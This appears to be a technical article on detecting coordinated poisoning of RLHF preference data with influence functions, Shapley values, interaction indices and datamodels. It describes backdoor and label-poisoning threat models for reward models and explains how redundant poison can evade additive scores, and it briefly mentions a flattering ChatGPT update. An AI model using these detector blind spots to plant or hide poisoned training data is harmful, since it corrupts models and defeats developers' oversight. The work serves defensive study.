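# Can additive data attribution catch coordinated poisoning of preference datasets?

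## Preference data, poisoning and additive scores

Preference data are records of human comparisons. Each record contains a prompt, two responses from a language model, and a label saying which response is better. Developers use these records to train chatbots to give answers that people like. Many of the labels come from people the developer has never met, so an attacker can try to submit false ones, a practice known as data poisoning. Data attribution methods trace a trained model's behaviour back to the training examples behind it, so an obvious use for them is finding poisoned labels. Most of these methods are additive, meaning they give each example a score and estimate the effect of a group by summing its members' scores. This may not work when the harm comes from poisoned labels acting together.

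### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its best-known early product is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring 40 contractors, selected with a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked competing outputs for the same prompt. The team used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce outputs with high rewards.

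A preference pair has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model $r$ gives every response a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that a person prefers the first response. It does so with the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises minus the log of that probability:

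$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the reward model scores the rejected response higher. The gradient from a pair is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and only 0.12 at a margin of 2. Once the reward model has learned a pair, even a false one, that pair has little further effect on the model's parameters.

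The reinforcement learning step trains the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty keeps its outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A false label therefore affects the language model indirectly, by distorting the reward model that scores every output during this step.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*) uses the language model itself as the reward model. It defines a response's reward as a constant times the log of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability at the start of training. DPO uses this reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

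Some current models are trained without human comparisons at this stage. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's reinforcement learning used only tasks whose answers a program can check, partly to avoid the noise of a learned reward model. Human comparisons remain in use, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers the company engages through data work platforms.

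### Who could poison the labels

A hired annotator is the most direct threat. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assume an attacker who contributes some of the prompts and labels the resulting pairs of responses, but cannot write the responses. They also assume that the developer reuses the prompts in later reinforcement learning. The attacker's prompts therefore reach that stage too, but the attacker can no longer label anything because the reward model grades the responses. The setting is realistic in one respect, because in the public Anthropic dataset they use, the same person chose the prompt and ranked the two responses. A developer could split those jobs between two people, which would make a lone attacker's task harder.

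*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with less control: an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote the model's responses up or down. The provider later trains on these votes, mixed with everyone else's. The paper challenges the common assumption that honest votes would dilute a few bad ones.

Suppliers of public datasets are a third route for poisoned data. Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often reuse published collections. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who adds pairs to such a collection but cannot control how anyone trains on it. The attacker has a commercial or political aim and wants the trained model to mention a chosen company or group more often, in a flattering or hostile light. The attacker in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) is more limited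 and only flips existing labels. Honest annotators disagree and make mistakes, so a flipped label is not suspicious in itself.

Reuse can also leave poisoned labels outside the data a team scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, took all its rewards from a reward model that others had released, and used a public preference dataset only for its prompts. False labels in that dataset could not have affected the run, but false labels in the reward model's training data could have, and scoring the project's own data would not find them.

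How likely such attackers are is a separate question. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies the same kind of attack on image generators, calls access to the annotation workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". The same caveat applies to most of this literature, because experimenters simulate the attacker by editing a dataset. This gives good evidence about what poisoned data does but very little about who could insert it.

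A poisoned example is one that an attacker has inserted or relabelled to change the trained model's behaviour. Some attacks plant behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word in the prompt. This behaviour is called a backdoor. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the reward model normally ranks a harmless response above a harmful one, but reverses the order when the trigger appears. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model passes them. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack needs no trigger.

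Coordinated poisoning here means poisoning by a group of examples whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The definition depends on effects, not intentions, so it excludes ten conspirators whose labels have purely additive effects but may include one annotator who repeats the same false judgement. Joint effects can also arise without an attacker. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* gave an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused this in combination. One of the changes was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These were changes to a training process rather than single examples, but in both cases checking items one at a time can miss their combined effect.

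### Scoring one example

Attribution starts with choosing a target function, the number whose change needs explaining. It could be the loss on a set of trusted comparisons or the reward margin on one pair. The leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in the target function after removing that example and retraining the model.

The definition is simple, but measuring the effects of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Even that count assumes training gives the same result every time. In practice, the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so results vary between runs and one example's effect easily disappears in the noise. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, measured the effects of only 50 text passages in a training set of 1,024, and averaging over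 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs.

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Suppose training has reached a minimum $\hat\theta$ of the average loss over $N$ examples. At that point the pulls of all the examples cancel. Take out example $i$ and its pull, the gradient $\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$, goes missing, so the parameters slide to a new balance. How far they slide depends on the curvature of the average loss, which the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of its second derivatives) describes: a short way where the loss is steeply curved, a long way where it is flat. To a first approximation the parameters move by $\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$. Multiplying by the gradient of the target function $f$ gives the predicted change in the target:

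$$\hat{I}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

The formula combines the target gradient, the inverse Hessian and the example's gradient. For preference data, the example's gradient comes from the Bradley–Terry loss. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss on a small validation set as the target. Its scores have the opposite sign because they measure the effect of giving an example more weight rather than removing it. A high positive score therefore marks an example that raises the validation loss, which is convenient for detection.

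Neural networks break the assumptions behind the derivation. Developers rarely train them to a true minimum, and the Hessian often has no usable inverse. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews these problems and notes that the usual repairs, which alter the curvature matrix until it has an inverse, also shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. The full Hessian of a large language model is also too large to invert, so every practical method replaces it with something easier to compute. The crudest method ignores curvature and compares gradients directly.

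### Why the scores add up and the effects need not

To estimate the effect of removing a whole group $S$, put the sum of its members' gradients into the formula:

$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) = \sum_{i \in S} \hat{I}(i)$$

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the estimate is additive because the same inverse-curvature matrix multiplies every member's gradient. The actual group effect, which is the change in the target function after someone removes the whole set and retrains, is not necessarily additive. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) trace the estimate's additivity to two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the removal and one for how the target responds to the parameters, though either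 response can be nonlinear.

Adding up individual influence scores can understate a group's effect by a factor of ten, as a toy example shows. A single parameter $\theta$ is the bonus that a reward model gives to bad responses when a trigger is present. Nine identical poisoned examples each pull $\theta$ towards 1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, and an ordinary penalty on large parameters pulls it towards 0, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. (Squared losses keep the arithmetic easy.) The total loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.9$. Retraining without one poisoned example lowers $\theta$ to 8/9, a change of about 0.011, which is close to the influence function's prediction of 0.010. Nine such scores add up to a predicted group effect of 0.09, but retraining without all nine examples lowers $\theta$ to 0, a change of 0.9.

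More accurate estimates of each example's effect would not help much. The nine exact leave-one-out effects sum to 0.1, which is still nine times too small. Each example looks unimportant because the other eight produce almost the same effect without it, which is known as masking. The nine examples supply nine tenths of the curvature along $\theta$, and the formula still includes that curvature after they are removed. This problem is probably bad for backdoors, because little of the clean data bears on the trigger.

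Adding individual scores can also overestimate a group's effect. Start the toy model with no poison and add examples one at a time. The first raises $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5 and the second only to 0.67, so doubling the first example's effect would overestimate their combined effect. Heo and colleagues warn of this case, in which additive scores count near-duplicates twice. The sum is also too large when two examples produce a behaviour only together. Removing either one eliminates the behaviour, so each gets a leave-one-out score equal to the full effect, and the scores add up to twice that effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a related group often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' effects, but this tendency in removal experiments isn't consistent enough for a defender to use it to correct the sums.

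Shapley values and datamodels do not depend on the first-order approximation, but like influence functions they are additive: they give each example one number and add the numbers up. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages an example's contribution over every order in which the examples could be added. A datamodel is a linear function that researchers fit to the results of many retrainings.

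### What a defender can do with the scores

The simplest way to use the scores is to flag the examples with the highest ones. Min and colleagues treat every pair that scores above a threshold as suspect. The result depends heavily on the validation set, which they design around the fault they are looking for. To find annotators who favour long answers regardless of quality, they use validation pairs in which the better answer is short. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor can't tailor the validation set in this way.

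The second use is to sum the scores over a suspected group, such as everything from one annotator or one batch from an outside supplier. The sum is supposed to predict what removing the group would change. Choi and colleagues warn that when the sum is near zero, the members may all be harmless, or some may push the target hard one way while others push it back. The scores also have to be in the right units. Sindlinger and colleagues, for instance, rescale every gradient to the same length so that a few unusually large ones do not dominate. This is sensible for ranking examples, but the rescaled scores no longer add up to a predicted change.

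A defender can also compute a matrix of scores, where each entry is the predicted effect of one training pair on the loss of another, and look for groups of pairs that support one another. In the toy example, the 81 entries linking the poisoned pairs are tiny, about 0.001 each, but they all have the same sign because removing any of the nine pairs makes the other eight harder to fit. The entries linking them to clean pairs without the trigger are zero. A defender can see this pattern without a validation set that contains the trigger. Choi and colleagues do something similar within a given group, sorting its members into clusters that reinforce or oppose one another, although the clusters' contributions still sum to the original estimate. But honest pairs on a shared topic should support one another too, so a block in the matrix is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

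### Three ways to fail

The scores may rank the poisoned examples too low. Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned example above a random clean one; 0.5 is chance. Additivity alone does not cause this problem. In the toy model, if the target is the trigger bonus, all nine poisoned examples outrank every clean pair without the trigger, because those pairs score exactly zero. If the target is instead the loss on a validation set without the trigger, the poisoned examples also score zero and the ranking is useless. That failure comes from the choice of target, so combining the scores differently would not fix it.

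Summing the scores of a group's examples may give the wrong size for the group's effect. A sum ten times too small is harmless if a developer only wants a shortlist for human reviewers and the order is right, but a developer who reads it as a forecast could wrongly decide that a suspect batch has too little effect to justify retraining. Developers can check the sum by removing the group, retraining and comparing the results. This takes far less compute than measuring every example's leave-one-out effect, but still needs several runs to average out the noise.

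Finally, the wrong examples may receive high scores. When a poisoned pair works only in combination with a clean one, leave-one-out gives both the same score. Deleting the clean pair would remove the behaviour, but it would also discard good data and leave the poison in place. High scores can also reflect a resemblance that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested for this by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact, then checking which sentences had high influence scores. Those sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. A developer about to delete data or dismiss an annotator needs stronger evidence than relevance on average.

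## What cooperative game theory says about examples that act together

Cooperative game theory is the mathematics of dividing what a group achieves among its members. A game has a set of players and a payoff function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of them. In a poisoning game, the players are the training examples, and $v(S)$ is the attacker's success when the developer trains only on the subset $S$. That success could be measured as the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the reward model prefers the harmful response. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same game with a more common payoff, the model's performance on test data. The mathematics is the same for either payoff, and the main practical difficulty in both cases is that computing each value of $v$ requires a training run.

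### The Shapley value

Imagine adding the $N$ examples of a dataset $D$ one at a time in a random order and retraining after each addition. The change in the payoff when example $i$ arrives is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders. Collecting the orders in which the same set $S$ comes before $i$ gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

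The weights make example $i$ equally likely to arrive at any position. The leave-one-out effect is the term of this sum in which every other example has already arrived.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only way of sharing out a payoff that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all the players add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole change from no data to all the data.
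- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every subset have the same value.
- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if the payoff is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

Efficiency, which requires the examples' values to sum to the full change in payoff, is the important axiom for coordinated poisoning. When examples are added in a given order, each marginal contribution starts from the payoff where the previous one ended, so the contributions sum to the full change. Averaging over orders keeps that sum. A joint effect therefore cannot vanish from the total, because in every order some example completes it and receives the credit. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, call this property group rationality and use it to divide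 a model's revenue among the people who supplied the data.

Leave-one-out effects, unlike Shapley values, need not add up to the full group's payoff. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a game in which three players together earn 25. The players' Shapley values are 32/6, 50/6 and 68/6, which add up to 25. Removing the players one at a time from the full group lowers the payoff by 2, 4 and 7, which add up to only 13.

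The same thing happens in the earlier toy model of nine identical poisoned examples. With $s$ of them present, the trigger bonus is $s/(s+1)$, so the first example added raises it by 0.5 and the ninth by only 0.011. But each example takes each position in a ninth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1, and the nine values add up to the true group effect of 0.9. The total is right because the Shapley average includes cases where an example's substitutes are absent.

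The guarantee applies only to the payoff the defender chose, which has to measure behaviour on the trigger, just as the target function of an influence score does. It also covers only the dataset as a whole. The axioms don't require the values of the examples in a suspect group to add up to the effect of removing that group.

### Indices for pairs and larger groups

A Shapley value cannot record whether an example works alone or with others. An interaction index gives a number to a pair or a larger set. For two examples $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ that contains neither, define

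$$\Delta_{ij} v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

This is the marginal contribution of $j$ when $i$ is present minus its marginal contribution when $i$ is absent. If it is positive, the examples add more to $T$ together than separately. If it is negative, they are partly redundant. If it is zero, neither affects what the other adds to $T$.

The answer can change with $T$, so an index has to average over many sets. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Guillermo Owen proposed such an average for pairs, two other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it to larger sets. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, then gave it an axiomatic basis. This is the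 Shapley interaction index, also called the Grabisch–Roubens index:

$$I(S) = \frac{1}{N-|S|+1} \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus S} \binom{N-|S|}{|T|}^{-1} \Delta_S v(T), \qquad \Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

For a single example, it equals the Shapley value. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, interpret the weights as probabilities: the set $S$ joins a group $T$ whose size is equally likely to be anything from zero to the maximum, and all groups of that size are equally likely.

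Zero is harder to interpret than a positive or negative value. For a pair, the index can be zero because the two examples never interact, or because they complement each other alongside some sets of examples and are redundant alongside others. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that, for three examples, $\Delta_S v(T) = 0$ means only that the third does not alter the interaction between the other two, which may still be strong.

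The Shapley interaction index also breaks the efficiency axiom. The values of single examples already add up to the whole payoff, so any interaction values add to that total. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives an example in which the payoff is 1 when all $n$ players are present and 0 otherwise. The pairwise indices then add up to $n/2$, which for ten players is five times the payoff.

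Their alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, restores efficiency. The user first chooses the largest set size to report. If that is two, the index of a single example is its effect when added to nothing, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and the index of a pair is

$$I^{\text{ST}}(ij) = \frac{2}{N} \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{N-1}{|T|}^{-1} \Delta_{ij} v(T)$$

This amounts to drawing a random order and computing $\Delta_{ij} v$ at the set of examples that precede both $i$ and $j$. Small sets receive more weight than large ones. The single and pairwise indices add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, and the pairwise ones include any effects that involve three or more examples.

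### A game with a threshold

Suppose an attacker inserts $m$ poisoned examples, and the attack succeeds if at least $k$ of them are in the training set. The payoff is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Clean examples never change the payoff, so they are null players, and including them does not affect the poisoned examples' values. Wang and Jia (2023) prove this for Shapley values in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, and it also holds for the interaction indices used here. The calculations therefore need only the $m$ poisoned examples.

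When examples are added in a random order, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at the $k$-th poisoned example. Each of the $m$ poisoned examples is equally likely to be the $k$-th, so each has a Shapley value of $1/m$, whatever the threshold $k$.

The leave-one-out effect depends on the threshold in an all-or-nothing way. If $m = k$, removing any one example makes the attack fail, so every example has an effect of 1 and the effects add up to $m$. If $m > k$, enough examples remain after any single removal, so every effect is 0. One spare poisoned example is enough to take the sum from $m$ times too large to nothing at all. (The coefficients of a datamodel fitted to this game depend on the sampling fraction.)

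Shapley values rank the examples correctly, since every poisoned example scores $1/m$ and every clean one scores 0. They are less accurate at predicting the effect of removing only some of the poisoned examples. If an attack uses ten poisoned examples but needs only three, the summed values predict that removing five would halve the attacker's success, but the attack still succeeds fully with the five that remain. Removing eight ends the attack, although their values add up to only 0.8. The sum is exact only if the defender finds and removes all ten.

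An interaction index ought to show that these examples work as a group. For a pair $i$, $j$, the outcome depends only on $t$, the number of other poisoned examples present. There are two cases in which the pair matters:

- If $t = k-2$, both examples together reach the threshold but neither does so alone. Then $\Delta_{ij} v = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$.
- If $t = k-1$, either example reaches the threshold alone, so the second is redundant. Then $\Delta_{ij} v = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

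For every other $t$ the result is 0. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the $m-1$ possible sizes, from $t = 0$ to $t = m-2$, the same total weight, $1/(m-1)$. If $k = m$, only the positive case occurs, because $t$ never reaches $m-1$, and the index is $1/(m-1)$. If $k = 1$, only the negative case occurs, and the index is $-1/(m-1)$. For every threshold $k$ from 2 to $m-1$, both cases occur with equal weight, so the index is 0.

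The smallest case has three poisoned examples, A, B and C, and the attack succeeds when at least two are present. The second to arrive completes the attack, and each comes second in two of the six orders, so each Shapley value is 1/3. Removing any one leaves two, which is still enough, so each leave-one-out effect is 0. For the pair A and B, $\Delta_{AB} v = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ when C is absent and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ when C is present. Each case has a weight of one half, so the pair's interaction index is 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues report the same zero for majority votes, of which this is the three-voter case, and they find it unexpected because it takes two votes to win. The index for all three examples together is −2, which they call "a non-intuitive number".

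The cancellation also follows from writing the index for $i$ and $j$ as the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always absent. The attack needs $k-1$ of the other $m-1$ examples when $j$ is present and $k$ of them when it is absent. The threshold doesn't affect Shapley values as long as the examples can reach it, so $i$ has a value of $1/(m-1)$ in both games and the difference is zero.

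The problem is not limited to sharp thresholds. Write $v(s)$ for the payoff with $s$ poisoned examples, and suppose they are interchangeable but success can rise gradually. The terms of the average then cancel in sequence, leaving

$$I(ij) = \frac{[v(m) - v(m-1)] - [v(1) - v(0)]}{m-1}$$

The pairwise index compares the effect of the last example with the effect of the first and ignores the shape of the curve between them. It is close to zero for any S-shaped relationship between dose and success, because the first poisoned example achieves almost nothing alone and the last adds almost nothing to the rest. In the toy model, the first example adds far more than the ninth, so the index is about −0.06 and correctly indicates redundancy.

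Moving from pairs to triples does not necessarily help. The Shapley interaction index for sets of $s$ examples, with $s$ at least 2, is zero whenever $k$ lies between $s$ and $m - s + 1$. With $m = 10$ poisoned examples and a threshold of $k = 5$, the index is zero for every set of two to five examples and −0.2 for every set of six.

Other indices weight the sets differently and avoid some of these zeros. The Shapley–Taylor index for A and B gives the set without C twice the weight of the set with C, and equals 1/3. More generally, if the threshold is at least two, no poisoned example has any effect alone, so the whole payoff is split equally among the pairs, and each pairwise index is $2/(m(m-1))$. These values reveal the group, but they are the same for any threshold from 2 to $m$, so they cannot distinguish examples that are all essential from ones that are mostly redundant.

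*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) shows that the Shapley–Taylor index can have the wrong sign. In its example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, but friction between each pair subtracts 0.1. The pairwise Shapley–Taylor indices are positive. The paper's own index, also called Faith-Shap, is computed by fitting single and pairwise terms as closely as possible to the payoffs of all subsets. It gives −0.091 per pair, close to the true −0.1.

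Applying the formulas to ten poisoned examples gives the following values. The interaction columns are for each pair.

| Examples needed, out of 10 | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.111 | −0.200 | −0.055 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | −0.030 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | −0.006 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
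| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.055 |

Faith-Shap is the most informative of the three here. It is negative when the attack needs fewer than about half the examples and positive when it needs more. It can still miss the interaction near the point where its sign changes. For example, when the attack needs two of three examples, the best-fitting pairwise term is exactly zero.

*A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) discusses how one might expect the Shapley interaction index to behave in win-or-lose games like this one. It would be near the group's joint Shapley value when the members succeed only together, and near the negative of that value when each can succeed alone. The threshold game matches the first expectation at $k = m$ and the second at $k = 1$. Most plausible attacks have $k$ between these values, because a single example rarely suffices and an attacker would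 want some spares. A pairwise index can therefore miss a coordinated group, as leave-one-out does, so a table of zeros is not evidence that no group exists.

### When a clean example shares the blame

Suppose instead that the attack needs one poisoned example and one clean example. Whichever is added second completes the attack, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Shapley values correct the double counting of leave-one-out effects, but the clean example still gets as much blame as the poisoned one. The symmetry axiom requires this tie because the two examples make the same difference to every subset, and the payoff function contains no information about who wrote them. The interaction index for the pair is 1, which correctly shows that they work together but doesn't identify which one the attacker inserted.

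The poisoned and clean examples no longer have equal values if one side has substitutes. Suppose the attack needs the poisoned example and any one of nine clean examples. The poisoned example then completes the attack unless it arrives before all nine, so its Shapley value is 0.9, and each clean example has a value of about 0.011. This situation is probably more common, since large datasets contain many similar clean examples, and it favours the defender. If the attack instead needs one particular clean example and any one of nine poisoned examples, the clean example has a value of 0.9 and each poisoned one about 0.011.

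A developer who trusts part of the data can use a restricted game defined by Fujimoto and colleagues, in which a fixed set $B$ is always present and the payoff of any other set $S$ is $v(S \cup B) - v(B)$. If $B$ is the trusted data and contains the clean example, only the nine poisoned examples share the payoff, and each gets 1/9. This works only if the trusted set is clean and includes whatever the poison depends on. If the clean example came from the same outside supplier as the poison, it remains a player and keeps its high score.

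### What the values cost

Computing exact Shapley values requires the payoff of every subset of examples. Thirty examples have about a billion subsets, and finding the payoff of each one requires training a model. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a hard search problem.

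The standard shortcut is to sample random orders of the examples and average the marginal contributions. Jia and colleagues bound the number of orders needed. For 1,000 examples, a payoff between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.1 million orders, or 2.1 billion training runs if each step requires training from scratch. This is a worst-case bound, and fewer orders usually suffice.

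Even so, the guarantee may be useless for finding poison. The error is the Euclidean distance between the full lists of true and estimated values. In the threshold game, a hundred poisoned examples have values of 0.01 each, so an estimate of zero for every example has an error of exactly 0.1 and would satisfy the guarantee.

Jia and colleagues' group-testing method trains on random subsets and uses each result to estimate all the values, so the number of training runs grows as $N(\log N)^2$ rather than $N^2 \log N$. Wang and Jia later found that this advantage does not show up clearly in practice. The method estimates differences between pairs of examples, and a subset is informative about a pair only if it contains exactly one of the two. By their formula, about 13% of the sampled subsets meet this condition for a given pair when there are 1,000 examples. Sampling orderings of the examples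 measures marginal contributions directly, with less noise when the dataset is small.

Another shortcut is to stop partway through each order. Data Shapley, a 2019 method by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, sets the remaining contributions to zero once they become negligible, on the assumption that later examples add little. That suits test accuracy, which tends to level off. In a threshold attack, however, the payoff stays at 0 until the $k$-th poisoned example arrives. Stopping at the first flat stretch would miss the jump, so a defender would have to compare the current payoff with the payoff on the full data before stopping.

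Interaction indices require even more computation. A dataset of 10,000 preference pairs has about 50 million pairs of examples and 167 billion triples. Dhamdhere and colleagues, working with words in a text rather than training examples, first select the most important words with a faster method and then compute interactions among those. A defender could do the same with training data, but a shortlist based on leave-one-out effects would exclude the redundant poison that the interaction index is meant to find.

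Treating each annotator as a single player is probably the most practical way to reduce the computation. With InstructGPT's 40 contractors as the players, one random order would take 40 training runs instead of tens of thousands. If one annotator supplied all the poison, that annotator's value would be the attack's full effect, instead of each poisoned example getting $1/m$ of it. If the poison came from several accounts, those accounts would be the players in the same threshold game.

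Recent methods need much less computing time, but mostly for small models. In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a second network to predict the Shapley values of the training data for any new test input. For a model trained on only 100 images of handwritten digits, this took about 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for Data Shapley. They save more time by treating groups of images as single players, but their error bound for the fastest version assumes that groups do not interact. Coordinated poison spread over several groups would violate that assumption.

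Yang and colleagues reduce the number of subsets instead. For each test input, they keep only the training examples that the model's structure links to it, such as its nearest neighbours, and they train on each distinct subset once. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, this cut the number of training runs from 1,126 million to 0.9 million, and the new values had a correlation of 0.84 with the standard ones. For a graph neural network, it cut the number from 28.2 million to 1.7 million, which is still far too many for a language model. The approximation relies on the excluded examples having little effect on what the others contribute. This may not hold for coordinated poison if some of the poisoned examples fall outside the selected set.

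In-Run Data Shapley estimates Shapley values from gradients during a single training run, which makes it the most realistic option for large models. But its estimates rely on a Taylor approximation around the actual training path. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on the graph network, it matched the standard Shapley values less closely than their own method did and was worse at selecting useful data.

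Neither Sun and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues test their new methods on poisoned data. Sun and colleagues remove the highest-scoring images and measure how much the model's predictions deteriorate. Yang and colleagues measure agreement with standard Shapley values, the usefulness of the selected data and the resources needed for retraining. These tests check whether the scores identify helpful examples, and a method could pass them while giving a hundred redundant poisoned examples scores too small to distinguish from noise.

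## When a linear model of the training set can predict group effects

A datamodel is a linear function that predicts one output of a trained model from the list of examples in the training set. It gives each example a weight, estimates all the weights from a single pool of retrained models, and predicts a group's effect by summing the members' weights. These sums are often right for image classifiers, although training a neural network is not a linear process and there is no obvious reason why they should be. The mathematics behind this success also describes attacks on which the sums fail badly.

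### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted these functions to image classifiers. For one target image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed share $p$ of the training set. This share is the sampling fraction.
2. Train a model from scratch on the subset and record its margin on the target image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class.
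3. Repeat this many times. Each run yields a list of ones and zeros, showing which examples were present, and a margin.
4. Fit a linear function from the lists to the margins by least squares, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This method, the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Choose the strength of the penalty by testing the fit on runs held back for the purpose.

The linear model predicts the margin after training on any subset $S$ as $\theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the weight of example $i$.

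Only the recorded margins depend on the target image, so the same pool of models can be used for every target, but the pool has to be large. For CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models at a sampling fraction of 0.5 and 1.5 million at 0.1. At 0.5, each model took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so training all 300,000 on a single processor would have taken 59 days. The reward models behind large chatbots take far longer to train, so a pool of this size is impractical for them.

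Fitting the linear model to 300,000 trained models without the lasso penalty gave worse predictions than fitting it to 10,000 with the best penalty. But the penalty could also hide poison. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) derives the lasso's effect on each weight when there are enough runs to ignore noise. At a sampling fraction of 0.5 and penalty strength $\lambda$, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by $2\lambda$, and any weight with magnitude below $2\lambda$ becomes zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a hundred poisoned examples that each change the margin by 0.015 would all get a weight of zero, even though together they change it by 1.5. This can happen even when the effects are perfectly additive, so it is a separate problem from coordination.

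### How well the sums predicted removals

The predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins on new random subsets of the same size. Predicting the effect of removing a chosen group from the full training set is harder, because the fit used only random subsets of one size. Ilyas and colleagues tried this for 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 satellite images from a second dataset. They removed groups of various sizes, up to 1,280 training images on CIFAR-10, and retrained 20 times per group to average out noise. They chose some groups by datamodel weights and others by influence scores or similarity to the target image.

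The correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. The rank correlations were 0.98 and 0.94. When the team removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, the predictions became noisier but the overall correlation stayed high.

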